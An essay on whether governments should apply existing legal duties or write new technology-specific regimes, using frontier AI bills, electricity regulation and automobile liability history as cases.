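# Adapting Old Duties or Writing New Rules for Transformative Technologies

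## The choice, and how to tell whether a regime held up

A government has two broad ways to bring a powerful new technology under law. It can apply duties that people and firms already owe, such as the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. Or it can write rules for that technology alone, often with a new office to run them. Legislators, judges and agencies have faced this choice over steamboats, electric light, cars, gene-splicing and the internet. They now face it over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

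On September 29, 2025, the US Senate received two AI bills, one adapting old duties and the other writing new rules. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm they cause. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to join and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

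Hawley evidently saw no need to choose between the two ideas, and both have come back since. A House Democrat floated a draft to make suing AI developers easier on the same day in October 2026 that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. After the November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers, EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) described plans for bills on both testing and liability.

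### Two poles and the ground between them

An old duty is a legal obligation that predates a technology and that a court, agency or legislature applies to it. A bespoke regime is a statute or set of rules that lawmakers write for one technology, often with its own regulator. Most responses fall between the two.

The smallest step is for a court to extend a precedent. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) gives the example of a California court that had to decide in 1859 whether a telegraph company was enough like the postal service to count as a common carrier, a category with settled legal obligations. An agency can go a little further and reinterpret its existing powers. The US Food and Drug Administration has validated medical devices with controlled trials, which are poorly suited to a diagnostic program that keeps learning from its patients. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, in Brookings'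 *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, thought the agency would probably have to adapt its standards.

A legislature can also change the general law. The AI LEAD Act comes close to this. It is a new statute about one technology, but almost everything in it (reasonable care, defects, warnings) comes from the existing law on dangerous products. Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed something similar for hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes their bill, which would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack. At the far end of the range, the legislature creates a new regime, as the Risk Evaluation Act would.

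Regimes often combine old duties with new rules. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering imposing a "duty of care" on AI developers and letting the commerce secretary request proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The duty is very old, but the proposal would add an official who could check compliance before anyone gets hurt.

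New law is often no stricter than old law. California created a new category for ride-sharing companies in 2013, after intensive lobbying, and gave them fewer obligations than taxis had. Conversely, a military lawyer could read the long-standing ban on indiscriminate weapons as forbidding some autonomous ones, without a new treaty. Both examples come from Crootof and Ard.

### The legal terms

Most of the old duties that matter here belong to tort law, under which an injured person can sue for compensation. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show the carelessness and that it caused the harm. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took care. Products liability, a maker's or seller's liability for harm from a defective product, draws on both.

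The AI LEAD Act would combine negligence with strict liability. A developer would be liable for careless design or warnings, and a claimant who challenged the design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The developer would also be liable for selling a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

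Liability of this kind applies after harm, though the prospect of paying may well change behaviour beforehand. Prior control means requirements that apply before any harm, such as licences, tests, inspections and reports. Every regime also needs a trigger, the fact that brings a product, firm or activity under the rule. The trigger in the Risk Evaluation Act is 10^26 operations, while the one in the liability bill is a definition of AI so wide that much ordinary software would meet it.

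The two approaches can be combined. Under the liability bill, a product that broke an applicable safety statute would automatically count as defective, while obeying the statute would help the developer's case without settling it. But a new regime can also remove an old duty through preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law, including its liability rules. A federal AI statute could add to the duties that state courts enforce or eliminate them, and a reader can't tell which from the statute's requirements alone.

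Lawmakers can also choose whether to word an obligation as a rule, such as a speed limit, or as a standard, such as "drive with care." Drivers know in advance what a rule requires, and the police can apply it easily, but a limit of 55 miles an hour is too fast in fog and perhaps too slow on an empty road at noon. A standard adjusts to these conditions, but drivers may learn what it required of them only when a court decides after a crash.

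Whether a law is a rule or a standard is a separate question from whether it is technology-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of the technology in use, though people often confuse the two. Crootof and Ard illustrate the difference with two noise laws. A law telling people with leaf blowers to be courteous and take reasonable steps is a standard for one technology, while a ban on any noise above 50 decibels at night is a rule for all of them. Neutrality is also a matter of degree, since a park can ban AK-47s, all guns, all weapons, or any activity that might hurt others.

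A law with neutral wording can still affect technologies unequally or go out of date, because of the assumptions behind it. Laws that require truckers to stop and rest may apply to every truck, but their drafters were picturing a human driver, and an autonomous truck that obeyed would stop even though it had no driver who needed rest. Property law once gave landowners the air above their land "up to the heavens". That principle mentions no technology, but it rested on the assumption that no one could make practical use of the air, and American courts abandoned it once there were aeroplanes. Broad wording also moves power from the legislature to whoever interprets the law later, including judges, regulators and the regulated companies.

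Specific laws age more visibly. New York, for example, still has a statute requiring a seat for the operator in public passenger lifts. But Crootof and Ard cite the legal scholar Paul Ohm's point that a law about one technology more or less expires when people stop using it. That could be an advantage for a legislature that doubts its own understanding of the technology.

### The law of the horse

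The best-known argument over whether a new technology should have its own law dates from the early years of the web. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued that it should not. Many cases involve horses, he wrote, including disputes over sales, racing, veterinary care and kicks. But a course that gathered those cases would be shallow, because the principles that decide them belong to contract, property and tort. Even someone entering the horse trade would do better to study those subjects. He concluded that lawyers should likewise develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

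His second argument is more important here. He wrote that mistakes in legislation were common at any time, and "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward". He pointed out that the law had not yet worked out what to do about the photocopier, and he thought lawyers' predictions about computers were likely to be false. He expected what he knew about cyberspace to be out of date in five years, if not five months.

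Easterbrook supported some new law. He wanted clearer rules, new property rights where none existed (in internet domain names, for instance) and institutions to help people strike bargains. But he opposed legislators writing detailed rules for technology they did not understand, and preferred default rules that people could easily reverse by private agreement.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that the same rule can have quite different effects in a new setting. He listed four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets, and architecture, by which he meant the built features of the world. Online, the architecture is code. A law against selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop, because children cannot easily hide their age. Website operators in 1999 could not see which visitors were children, so the same law lost most of its force online. It had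 relied on an unstated assumption that sellers could see their customers.

Lessig added that code is a human choice and that governments can push to change it. Lawmakers could leave a rule alone and change the technology to suit it, for example by having browsers signal that a user is a minor. He also worried about this approach, since people may mistake a software restriction for a fact of nature and never realise that a government is behind it.

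Easterbrook and Lessig were partly answering different questions. Easterbrook gives good reason to doubt that legislators will draft well in a hurry, but he does not show that a general rule keeps working after the facts it relied on change. Lessig's point was that it may stop working, and the examples of the truck and the aeroplane support him.

### Choosing an analogy

Crootof and Ard would have lawyers start from the uncertainty a technology has produced, rather than from whether the technology is exceptional. It may be unclear whether existing law applies, whether that law still achieves its aim, or which institution has the authority and competence to decide. Lawyers should then consciously choose a more permissive or a more precautionary stance before deciding whether to stretch existing law, write new law, or, in rare cases, rethink the whole regime.

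Each of those responses depends on analogies. To choose an analogy, Crootof and Ard look for a technology's "legally salient characteristics", the traits that matter for the purpose of the law in question. Wagons and cars both have four wheels, which is relevant to a statute on axles but not to one on speed. In 1916 a federal court in Montana considered whether a statute that let the government seize wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas also applied to cars. The statute might have covered a car full of liquor if it was about carrying liquor, but not if it was about wagons. The court held that it did not cover cars.

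The way someone frames the question often determines the answer. Someone who asks whether Uber is more like a taxi firm or a data company will choose an existing body of law, while someone who asks whether any existing law fits Uber will tend to favour a new one. Advocates know this, and Senator Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car before asking, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The comparison works when a child is injured and the maker could have prevented it, but less well for behaviour that the maker never designed. The drafters seem to have noticed this, because their bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design.

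According to Crootof and Ard, legal decision-makers overwhelmingly prefer to stretch existing law. Doing so takes less effort and is more familiar, and people who disagree about first principles can still agree that one case resembles another. Sometimes the result is useless, as when treaties of 1930 and 1936 held submarines to the rules for surface warships, which had to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before attacking it. A submarine has no room for passengers and cannot safely escort a ship to port. Navies widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War, though it technically still binds the states that signed. Crootof and Ard think new law may be the better response when every available analogy leaves out something that the law's purpose depends on.

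In a review for Brookings, Gutierrez examined fifty gaps that AI had opened or would open in US regulation. Of these, 42 percent were problems of classification and only 12 percent were new in kind. That count supports the view that general law is nearly always enough, but it weights every gap equally, and one new problem could matter more than twenty problems of classification.

### Four tests

The real challenge to a regime comes some years after its rules are set, because of capability growth, which is any later increase in what the technology can do, how far it reaches or how widely people use it. Four tests help to judge whether the regime held up.

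Reach is whether the regime binds whoever can prevent the harm. The AI LEAD Act mainly targets developers, but it would also cover companies that substantially modify a system or deploy one whose developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's jurisdiction. The Risk Evaluation Act would bind only those above its computing threshold. An equally dangerous system built later with less computing would not be covered until the energy secretary proposed a new definition and Congress approved it by joint resolution.

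The test of stringency is whether the required care rises with the danger. In principle, a standard such as reasonable care adjusts automatically, because more danger makes more precaution reasonable, while a fixed numerical limit stays the same until someone changes it. Whether courts tighten the standard in practice can only be checked against cases.

Enforcement depends on whether anyone can detect a breach and act on it. A lawsuit needs a victim who knows about the injury, can trace it to a cause and can sue a defendant able to pay damages. An inspector needs access, expertise and a budget. A law can look severe even when victims are unable to sue or inspectors are unable to inspect.

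Cost is the useful activity that a regime prevents, and it is the hardest of the four to see. Crootof and Ard mention the Food and Drug Administration's caution about irradiating food, which may have allowed deaths from bacterial infection that irradiation would have prevented, though nobody can identify any victims. Still, the industry that a regime restrains will naturally oppose it if it is too strict. Crootof and Ard expect less organised pressure to correct the mistake when regulators wrongly class a technology as safe.

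A regime needs all four. A total ban on electric light, for example, would have been absurd, even though it would have bound every electric company, demanded the utmost care and been easy to police.

### What historical comparison can support

There are few historical cases to test, and none are controlled. Nobody can rerun the spread of the car under different liability law and compare the number of deaths. If accidents fell after a statute passed, the cause may have been better engineering, or the statute may have prompted that engineering, and the two explanations are hard to separate a century later. The record is also skewed, because historians are more likely to record an explosion or an absurd restriction than a duty that worked without incident for fifty years. The cases can therefore show that a certain kind of failure is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens.

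Historical examples are also easy to distort. American steamboat law regulated the boilers themselves. But in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, Tom Wheeler concludes from history that effective regulation addresses a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. He writes that governments regulated railway rates and worker safety, not tracks and switches.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. It examines four technologies, chosen mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vermeer compared the four technologies on several traits and found that each had been governed differently.

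| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | High barriers to entry | Physical assets to control | What governments and researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaties, an international agency, controls on fissile material |
| The internet | No | Falling over time | Yes | Public funding, then standards set by private bodies |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | US export controls, largely dismantled soon after 1996 |
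| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | A voluntary pause by scientists, then agreed guidelines |

He then considers three possible futures. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like the nuclear model may suit it. If it poses little risk, governments can mostly leave it to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he leans towards the genetic engineering model and warns against repeating the encryption controls, which hurt American software firms and weakened security without keeping strong encryption from determined users.

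Each recommendation comes from a belief about AI, with the history brought in only afterwards. Two people could accept all four of Vermeer's histories and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks the risks are grave and the other does not. Vermeer acknowledges the limits of the exercise, repeating a remark that half the lessons of history are wrong and nobody knows which half. The facts can also change after a government has adopted a historical model. If people can one day build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, he notes, controlling the physical equipment may stop working, and an agency modelled on nuclear regulation would have very little left to inspect.

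## Does the old duty tighten as danger grows? Electricity in the United States

Anyone deciding whether a new technology needs new law should first list the duties that already apply to it, then ask whether each requires more care as the danger rises. Electricity in the United States is a good test case. Britain passed an Electric Lighting Act in 1882, but American states mostly passed scattered statutes on poles, wires and rights of way, and left judges to decide what duties electric companies owed people who might touch a live wire.

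The judges could apply two old duties. Companies had to take reasonable care, and certain kinds of business had to serve everyone at a reasonable price. The duty of care adapted fairly well to greater danger. The duty to serve worked, though people disagreed about whom it benefited, until the industry grew beyond the reach of the governments that enforced it.

### The highest degree of care

The best short guide to the early accident cases is Mason (1904), a Kansas Supreme Court opinion in *Metropolitan Street-railway Co. v. Gilbert*. Edward Gilbert touched the end of a broken telegraph or telephone wire in a public street. The wire did not belong to the street railway, but it had fallen across the railway's wire and picked up its current. The trial judge told the jury that the railway owed people in the street the "highest degree of care", which included finding and dealing with stray wires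 like this one. Gilbert won. The railway's only argument on appeal was that it owed just ordinary diligence, and the court unanimously rejected it.

Mason wrote that every court accepted that electric companies had to be very careful, but that judges explained this in two ways. Many applied plain negligence law, under which a company owed ordinary care in proportion to the danger, and a deadly current called for a great deal of care. Others had developed a special doctrine from the law on passenger carriers. Railways already owed their passengers all possible skill and care, because a small lapse could kill people who had to travel that way. A North Carolina judge thought these reasons applied "with double force" to companies that hung deadly wires over a street. He added that companies could bear this duty, since a competent one could easily put up wires that would not break or touch each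 other.

Pennsylvania's judges gave a reason that may be better. Someone walking past can't tell a harmless wire from a lethal one, but the company knows, or ought to know, which wires are lethal.

In 1895, Simon Croswell's *A Treatise on the Law Relating to Electricity* had drawn a scale of care from the American cases, and Mason quoted it. If wires carry only a harmless current, as telegraph and telephone wires did, ordinary care may be enough. If they carry a current so strong that carelessness will probably cause serious accidents, the company owes "the highest that human prudence is equal to". It owes the same care when a harmless wire hangs dangerously close to a high-tension one, which was roughly the situation in Gilbert's case. Croswell was not hostile to the industry, having worked in General Electric's law department.

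As electricity became far more dangerous between the telegraph and the electric tram, the duty tightened without any legislature having to act. The duty depended on location and available safeguards as well as voltage. Kentucky's judges wanted perfect insulation wherever people had a right to go for work or pleasure, but accepted somewhat less at remote points. Colorado's judges asked for the highest care that was practical "under the known methods and present state of its particular art". Under that wording, a company would have to do more once engineers invented a better safeguard, even if the danger stayed the same.

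Some courts resisted the stronger language. In *Calumet Electric St. Ry. Co. v. Grosse*, an 1897 Illinois appeal, Judge Shepard threw out a $1,000 award to a telephone lineman. The man had been swinging a new telephone wire over a street railway's feed wires for about a mile and a half when the new wire touched a bare spot and shocked him. The spot was high above the street and visible only from close up. The trial judge had told the jury that the company owed the "utmost degree of care", which Shepard took to mean everything that human ingenuity could suggest. He held that the law did not require so much for a wire beyond the reach of anyone using the street normally. Kentucky's distinction between busy and remote places might have led to the same result.

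Mason complained that courts that kept to the ordinary-care formula had never considered how peculiar electricity was. He may have overstated how much the choice of formula mattered. Judges in a later North Carolina case collected about a dozen phrases that courts had used for the duty, from "all reasonable precaution" to "the utmost degree of care", and concluded that all of them meant the care a prudent man would take in the circumstances. Still, a jury may take the phrases to mean different things, and Shepard ordered a new trial partly because he thought the jury in his case probably had.

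These opinions establish that the legal standard rose, but showing that companies hung their wires more carefully as a result would require accident figures from before and after the change.

### Short of strict liability

Some lawyers went further. In *The Law of Electricity* (1891), Thompson suggested that a company using something so dangerous for its own profit perhaps ought to be a "quasi-insurer", liable to outsiders for the harm its current did, however careful it had been. In *National Telephone Company v. Baker* (1893), an English judge used similar reasoning to rule that an electric railway might be liable for the current it created, even without negligence. Mason knew of no American court that had gone that far.

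New York's highest court had come close in 1892. The Hudson River Telephone Company sued an electric railway in Albany for disturbing its lines, partly by letting current leak from the rails through the ground into the telephone company's earthed wires. Judge Maynard compared the railway to a landowner who stores water for power and floods the neighbours. He saw "no great hardship" in making the owner of a current contain it, as the landowner must contain the water.

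He still decided for the railway. The legislature had authorised it in 1862 to use any motive power except steam. Streets exist mainly for travel, and the telephone company had accepted its place in them on condition that it did not get in the way. Some of the interference was also unavoidable unless the railway switched to a costlier, less efficient and more dangerous system.

This case was about disrupted telephones, so it does not fully explain why courts refused strict liability when someone was hurt. But Maynard was plainly reluctant to penalise a company for providing a lawful public service as well as anyone then knew how, and judges in the accident cases seem to have felt the same. Oregon's judges said companies did not need perfect apparatus, and Colorado's judges limited the duty to precautions consistent with running the business.

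When no practicable precaution would have prevented an accident, strict liability makes the company pay, whereas the American rule of highest care left the victim to bear the loss. North Carolina's judges rejected one claim because the evidence showed that the company had exercised every possible care. The two rules were probably closer in practice, because Croswell listed a falling or sagging wire as evidence of negligence, and a company whose wire was lying in the road would have had to explain how it got there.

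### What private wiring codes added

Insurers gave electricians the practical detail that an instruction to take the highest degree of care lacked, such as how thick the insulation should be or which switch to buy. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued wiring rules in 1881, and insurers charged less for buildings that complied. In 1897 engineers, insurers and other professional bodies agreed on a National Electrical Code. Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical parts, published a list of approved fittings in 1898.

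This was prior control by private bodies, and courts could not have provided it. A judge hears one dispute at a time, usually after an injury, and has no laboratory for testing switches and no inspectors to send into a house before a fire. The codes also helped juries in negligence cases, who could more easily decide whether a company was careless if the trade had written down what careful people do.

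Insurers, however, wanted to prevent fires in the buildings they insured, and a pedestrian's death under a street wire might cost them nothing. The city government forced New York's overhead wires underground in 1889 and 1890, after several deaths and a newspaper outcry. Most of the city's electrical system was switched off for a time during the work. Not every lawyer expected much from such public rules, and Thompson titled one section of his treatise "Futility of attempts at statutory regulation".

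### A reasonable price for everyone

The duty of care did not help a customer whom the only electric company in town overcharged or refused to serve. The law had no remedy in most trades, because owners could choose their customers and set their prices, except in a few "public callings." Wyman (1911), in *The Special Law Governing and All Others Engaged in Public Employment*, described private callings as the rule and public ones as the exception, and considered this the most striking feature of the law on business relations.

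The Supreme Court enlarged the exception in *Munn v. Illinois*, a case from its 1876 term, after Illinois had capped the prices of Chicago's grain elevators. *The Public Law of Public Utilities*, by Macey and Richardson, recounts that the owners, Munn & Scott, conceded that a state could stop them from injuring their neighbours but denied that a legislature could turn private property into a public warehouse just by declaring it one. Illinois admitted that it had no direct precedent for regulating a warehouse's charges, but it won because the Court accepted price controls on businesses "affected with a public interest".

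Nobody was sure how far that phrase went. Felix Frankfurter, who later joined the Supreme Court, taught his Harvard students that there were two questions to settle: which callings were public, and how much the law should control them. According to Macey and Richardson, progressives wanted legislatures to decide which callings were public, while their opponents wanted to limit the category to businesses that the common law had already regulated or that held a privilege from the state. By the 1930s the courts had largely left the matter to legislatures. Electric companies were a fairly easy case on either view because they needed a franchise, meaning official permission to run wires along the streets.

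At first cities did most of the regulating, through the terms of those franchises. The states then took over. About thirty of them already had railroad commissions, mostly weak ones concerned with operations and safety. Massachusetts put electricity under its gas commission in 1887. The idea began to spread quickly in 1907, when Wisconsin gave its railroad commission power over electric companies and New York set up a Public Service Commission. Bradley's *The Origins of Political Electricity* counts 33 commissions with power over electricity by 1915 and 40 by 1934.

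The commissions were a new kind of office that enforced an old duty. A commission could set a reasonable rate for every customer at once, without waiting for one of them to sue. It could also have powers that had never been part of the duty. Wisconsin's, for instance, controlled the securities that utilities issued and required new companies to get a certificate before entering the market.

Historians and economists still disagree about whom this served. Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, had called for regulation as early as 1898, when he told the industry's trade association that competition frightened investors and made capital expensive. He proposed giving each company an exclusive territory and letting public bodies fix its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. Most other executives disliked the idea until they began to fear that cities would buy them out. John Commons, the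 economist who drafted Wisconsin's law, had worked closely with Insull on an influential report. Insull also had a lot to gain, since about 45 firms had the legal right to sell electricity in Chicago in 1907.

Bradley, who ran a pro-market research institute, concludes that the companies wanted protection from competitors and got it. His best evidence is a 1978 study by the economist Gregg Jarrell. In 1912, electricity prices were 46 percent lower in states that regulated early than in those that regulated later, and output was 23 percent higher. If commissions had been a remedy for monopoly, one would expect the states with high prices to have regulated first. By 1917, prices and profits in the early states had risen relative to the others.

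The blog post *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* sets out a rival explanation. A company could not move a power station once it was built, which left the company vulnerable to city politicians, many of whom were corrupt. Investors may have needed the protection of a state commission, and somewhat higher prices, before they would build more. Christopher Knittel found in 2006 that states with capacity shortages and few electrified homes regulated early, which fits this explanation. John Neufeld found in 2008 that states with a lot of capacity per person also regulated early, which fits for a different reason, since those states had more investment to protect.

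Thomas Lyon and Nathan Wilson tested the two explanations in 2012, using data from 1902 to 1937. If commissions had reassured investors, construction should have sped up after states adopted them, but Lyon and Wilson found that it slowed.

That makes it more likely that the utilities gained at their customers' expense, though the evidence is not conclusive. States chose when to regulate, and prices in the cheapest ones might have moved back towards the average under any system. The national average price also fell, on Bradley's figures, from 2.48 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1912 to 1.97 cents in 1917, so customers were doing reasonably well in absolute terms. But the commissions had room to interpret what counted as "reasonable", and Insull was happy with how they used it. He noted in 1917 that they were approving about 90 percent of applications to raise rates.

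### When the current crossed state lines

Early power stations served a neighbourhood, so a city or state could regulate the whole business until better transmission let power cross state lines. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Federal vs. State Regulation in 1930* (2022), a reprint of a 1930 article, puts the share of American power that crossed state lines at 9.06 percent in 1926 and roughly 15 percent in 1929. The figures come from different surveys, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain. A Senate report from 1935 gives 17.8 percent for 1933, when more power crossed state lines than the whole country had generated in 1913.

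The legal problem became pressing in a dispute over a small contract. In 1917 the Narragansett company of Rhode Island agreed to supply the Attleboro company of Massachusetts with electricity for twenty years at a fixed rate, delivering it at the state line. Attleboro dismantled its own generating plant. Costs then rose, and by 1924 Narragansett was losing money on the contract. Rhode Island's commission found that the contract was hurting service to the company's more than 70,000 other customers and ordered a higher rate.

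Sanford (1927), in *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company*, held for the Supreme Court that the commission had no power to do this. States could regulate what a local company charged local consumers, even for energy from another state. But the commission's order applied to a wholesale sale across a state line, and it directly burdened interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. Sanford pointed out that if Rhode Island could raise the price to help its residents, Massachusetts could lower it to help its own. Neither state could set the rate, so only Congress could regulate it, and Congress had passed no law on the subject.

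Louis Brandeis dissented. Less than 3 percent of Narragansett's electricity went to Attleboro, and he thought the problem was essentially local. He also saw no sign that Congress, by staying silent, had meant to exempt the company from regulation. His position would have kept the old duty in force in this case. It is less clear how it would have worked for a company that sold half its power in other states, each with its own commission and voters.

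Nobody had repealed the duty to charge reasonable rates, but no government was left with the authority to enforce it on wholesale power sales between states. The share of power sold this way was growing every year.

Meanwhile, holding companies, which own controlling shares in other companies, were buying local utilities and linking them into systems that covered many states. A state commission could examine the local utility's books, but the people who made the important decisions might be a thousand miles away. Cudahy recalls in *70th Anniversary Celebration of the Federal Power Act* that state regulators tried to control the holding companies and failed. Insull had built one of the largest, which collapsed in 1932.

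### The two acts of 1935

Congress responded with the Public Utility Act of 1935, which contained two statutes. One amended existing water power legislation and renamed it the Federal Power Act. It closed the gap that Attleboro had exposed by giving the Federal Power Commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. The states kept control of retail rates.

The content of the duty hardly changed. Congress declared the business of selling electricity to the public to be "affected with a public interest", the phrase from *Munn*, and required wholesale rates to be "just and reasonable". Both phrases would have been familiar to a lawyer in the 1880s. But Congress added a regulator whose territory was as large as the market, and gave it new powers to review mergers, order utilities to connect their systems and establish what their property had actually cost.

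The courts then interpreted the commission's authority broadly. *Jersey Central Power & Light Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1943) concerned a company whose line ended at a riverbank inside New Jersey, where it sold power to a second New Jersey company whose own lines connected with Staten Island. Federal investigators used logs to identify moments when all the current entering a shared substation came from Jersey Central while some was flowing on to New York. They examined 184 of about 25,000 readings, and only 12 from the period before the disputed transaction showed such a flow. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough to make Jersey Central a public utility under federal law. The majority reasoned that companies could otherwise escape regulation by selling to a middleman before the power left the state.

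The second statute, the Public Utility Holding Company Act, broke much more sharply with the past because it restricted who could own a utility, whereas the old duty had governed how a utility treated its customers. A holding company could generally keep utilities in several states only if they could operate as a single integrated system. Many of the big groups had to break up, and the industry reorganised, in Cudahy's words, into "handy-sized state-bounded companies". Congress had thus extended regulation to fit the interstate market and also reduced the companies to a size state commissions could handle.

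Congress took eight years after the Attleboro decision to close the gap. Cudahy, a federal appeals judge, suggested that the gap was not Roosevelt's main concern when a quarter of the population was out of work. He traced both acts, along with several other New Deal statutes, "in some measure" to the collapse of the holding companies and the related problems of the power industry. If the holding companies had stayed solvent, the gap might have lasted longer.

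### How the old duties did on the four tests

The duty of care adjusted very well to greater danger. Judges disagreed about its wording but agreed that more dangerous wires required more precaution, and they didn't need a new statute to reach that conclusion. The duty to charge reasonable rates has no built-in way to tighten as danger grows.

The old duties had a more mixed record in whom they covered. Negligence law covered the company whose current did the damage, even when another company's wire had fallen. It gave less protection to the companies' own workers, who were presumably near live wires more often than anyone. Croswell begins his chapter on them with assumption of risk, the doctrine that an employee who knew of a danger could be taken to have accepted it. The duty to serve at reasonable rates covered every utility until the market crossed state lines, and then Congress had to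 pass a law to extend it.

Enforcing the duty of care depended on lawsuits, which suited electricity better than they would suit many other technologies. Someone burned by a wire knows it at once and can usually find out whose current it was. The commissions could act without an injured person bringing a case, but they were closer to the companies. In 1926 Insull gave a six-figure sum to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, then chairman of the commission that regulated Insull's Chicago utility. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him.

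The duty to use the highest degree of care does not seem to have held the industry back. American output rose from 4.5 million megawatt-hours around 1900 to 17.2 million in 1910, while judges were using their strongest language about fallen wires. The commissions may have limited growth more. If Lyon and Wilson are right, the commissions discouraged some new capacity, leaving customers with less electricity than they would otherwise have had.

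## Does the duty bind whoever can prevent the harm? Automobiles

In the electrical accident cases, the company that owed the duty of care usually owned the wires and could repair them. With cars, the person who owed the duty often couldn't prevent the harm. Drivers owed reasonable care to other people on the road, but manufacturers chose the wheels, brakes and steering column, and for years they owed almost nothing to anyone except the dealers who bought from them. So a government that has listed the existing duties should also ask who owes each one, and whether that person can prevent the harm.

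American judges extended the duty of care to car makers in two steps, in 1916 and 1968. In 1966, before the second step, Congress created a regulatory regime specifically for vehicle safety, which operated alongside the old duty from then on.

### Drivers first

When cars appeared, American judges mostly treated them as another kind of carriage. A motorist had the same right to use the road as someone with a horse, and owed the same reasonable care to others on it. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), a Georgia appeals court rejected the argument that cars belonged in the same legal class as ferocious animals. The court wrote that people had to fear "the ferocity of those who drive them". States soon added registration, speed limits and driving licences, but these too applied to owners and drivers.

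That was partly reasonable, because bad driving causes many crashes. But drivers often had no money to pay for the harm. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, reports that car accidents accounted for 29 percent of accidental deaths in 1929, when only 27 percent of registered cars had liability insurance. A committee that studied these accidents in 1932 found that 79 percent of people permanently disabled in accidents with uninsured cars received nothing, compared with 4 percent when the car was insured. By 1935 a majority of states had passed laws pressing owners to buy insurance or prove that they could pay.

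Insurance helped victims after a crash, but it did not make cars stronger. A careful driver could still die because a wooden wheel broke, and had no practical way to find the weak wood beforehand.

### Privity

Someone hurt by a badly made car could not simply sue the manufacturer, because the doctrine of privity limited the duty of care to people who had a contract with the defendant. The leading case was *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), which the English Court of Exchequer decided in the era of mail coaches.

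Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply a coach and keep it in safe condition. Nathaniel Atkinson and his partners had a separate contract to provide the horses and drivers, and they hired Winterbottom. According to Winterbottom, the coach broke down in August 1840 because of hidden defects, and the fall lamed him for life. He sued Wright, with whom he had no contract.

The judges ruled against him without needing to decide whether Wright had been careless. Lord Abinger feared "an infinity of actions", since any passenger or passer-by could bring the same claim. He also thought it unfair to let a stranger reopen a contract after the supplier had satisfied the customer. Baron Alderson thought that once judges let anyone outside the contract sue, they would have no reason to turn away the next fifty claimants. Abinger accepted that the driver might be left with no remedy.

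Wright's lawyer argued that if Winterbottom could sue, every victim of a recent railway accident at Versailles could sue the manufacturer of the defective axle. He meant this as an absurd consequence, but it is now a fair description of products liability.

The case was a weak foundation for a general rule about manufacturers. Wright had contracted to supply and maintain the coach but had not made it. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, the 1932 decision in which the House of Lords allowed a consumer to sue a manufacturer, Lord Macmillan pointed out that Winterbottom had never alleged a breach of any duty owed to him personally. English and American courts still came to read the case as holding that a supplier owed a duty of care only to its immediate buyer.

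The rule did less damage when people bought their goods from local craftsmen. But as Gifford explains, factories and railways put a chain of distributors and retailers between the maker and the user. A car company that sold only to dealers could therefore owe a duty of care to them but not to the people who drove or rode in its cars.

### The wheel on MacPherson's Buick

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer in Schenectady, New York. While he was in the car, the defective wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect and that Buick had not inspected the wheel.

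Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, held for New York's highest court that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care. He started from an exception to privity that New York had recognised for decades. In *Thomas v Winchester*, a supplier put the wrong label on a poison and sold it to a druggist, who sold it to a customer. The customer could sue the supplier, because a mislabelled poison is likely to injure anyone who gets it.

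Later judges had disagreed about how far this exception went. Courts refused to apply it to a balance wheel on a circular saw and to a steam boiler that exploded. But in 1882 they applied it to a scaffold, whose builder knew that a painter's workmen would stand on it, and later to a large coffee urn that blew up in a restaurant. Buick argued that the exception covered only things whose normal function was to injure or destroy, such as poisons, explosives and weapons. Cardozo replied that nobody thinks of a coffee urn that way, since an urn or a scaffold is dangerous only if someone makes it badly.

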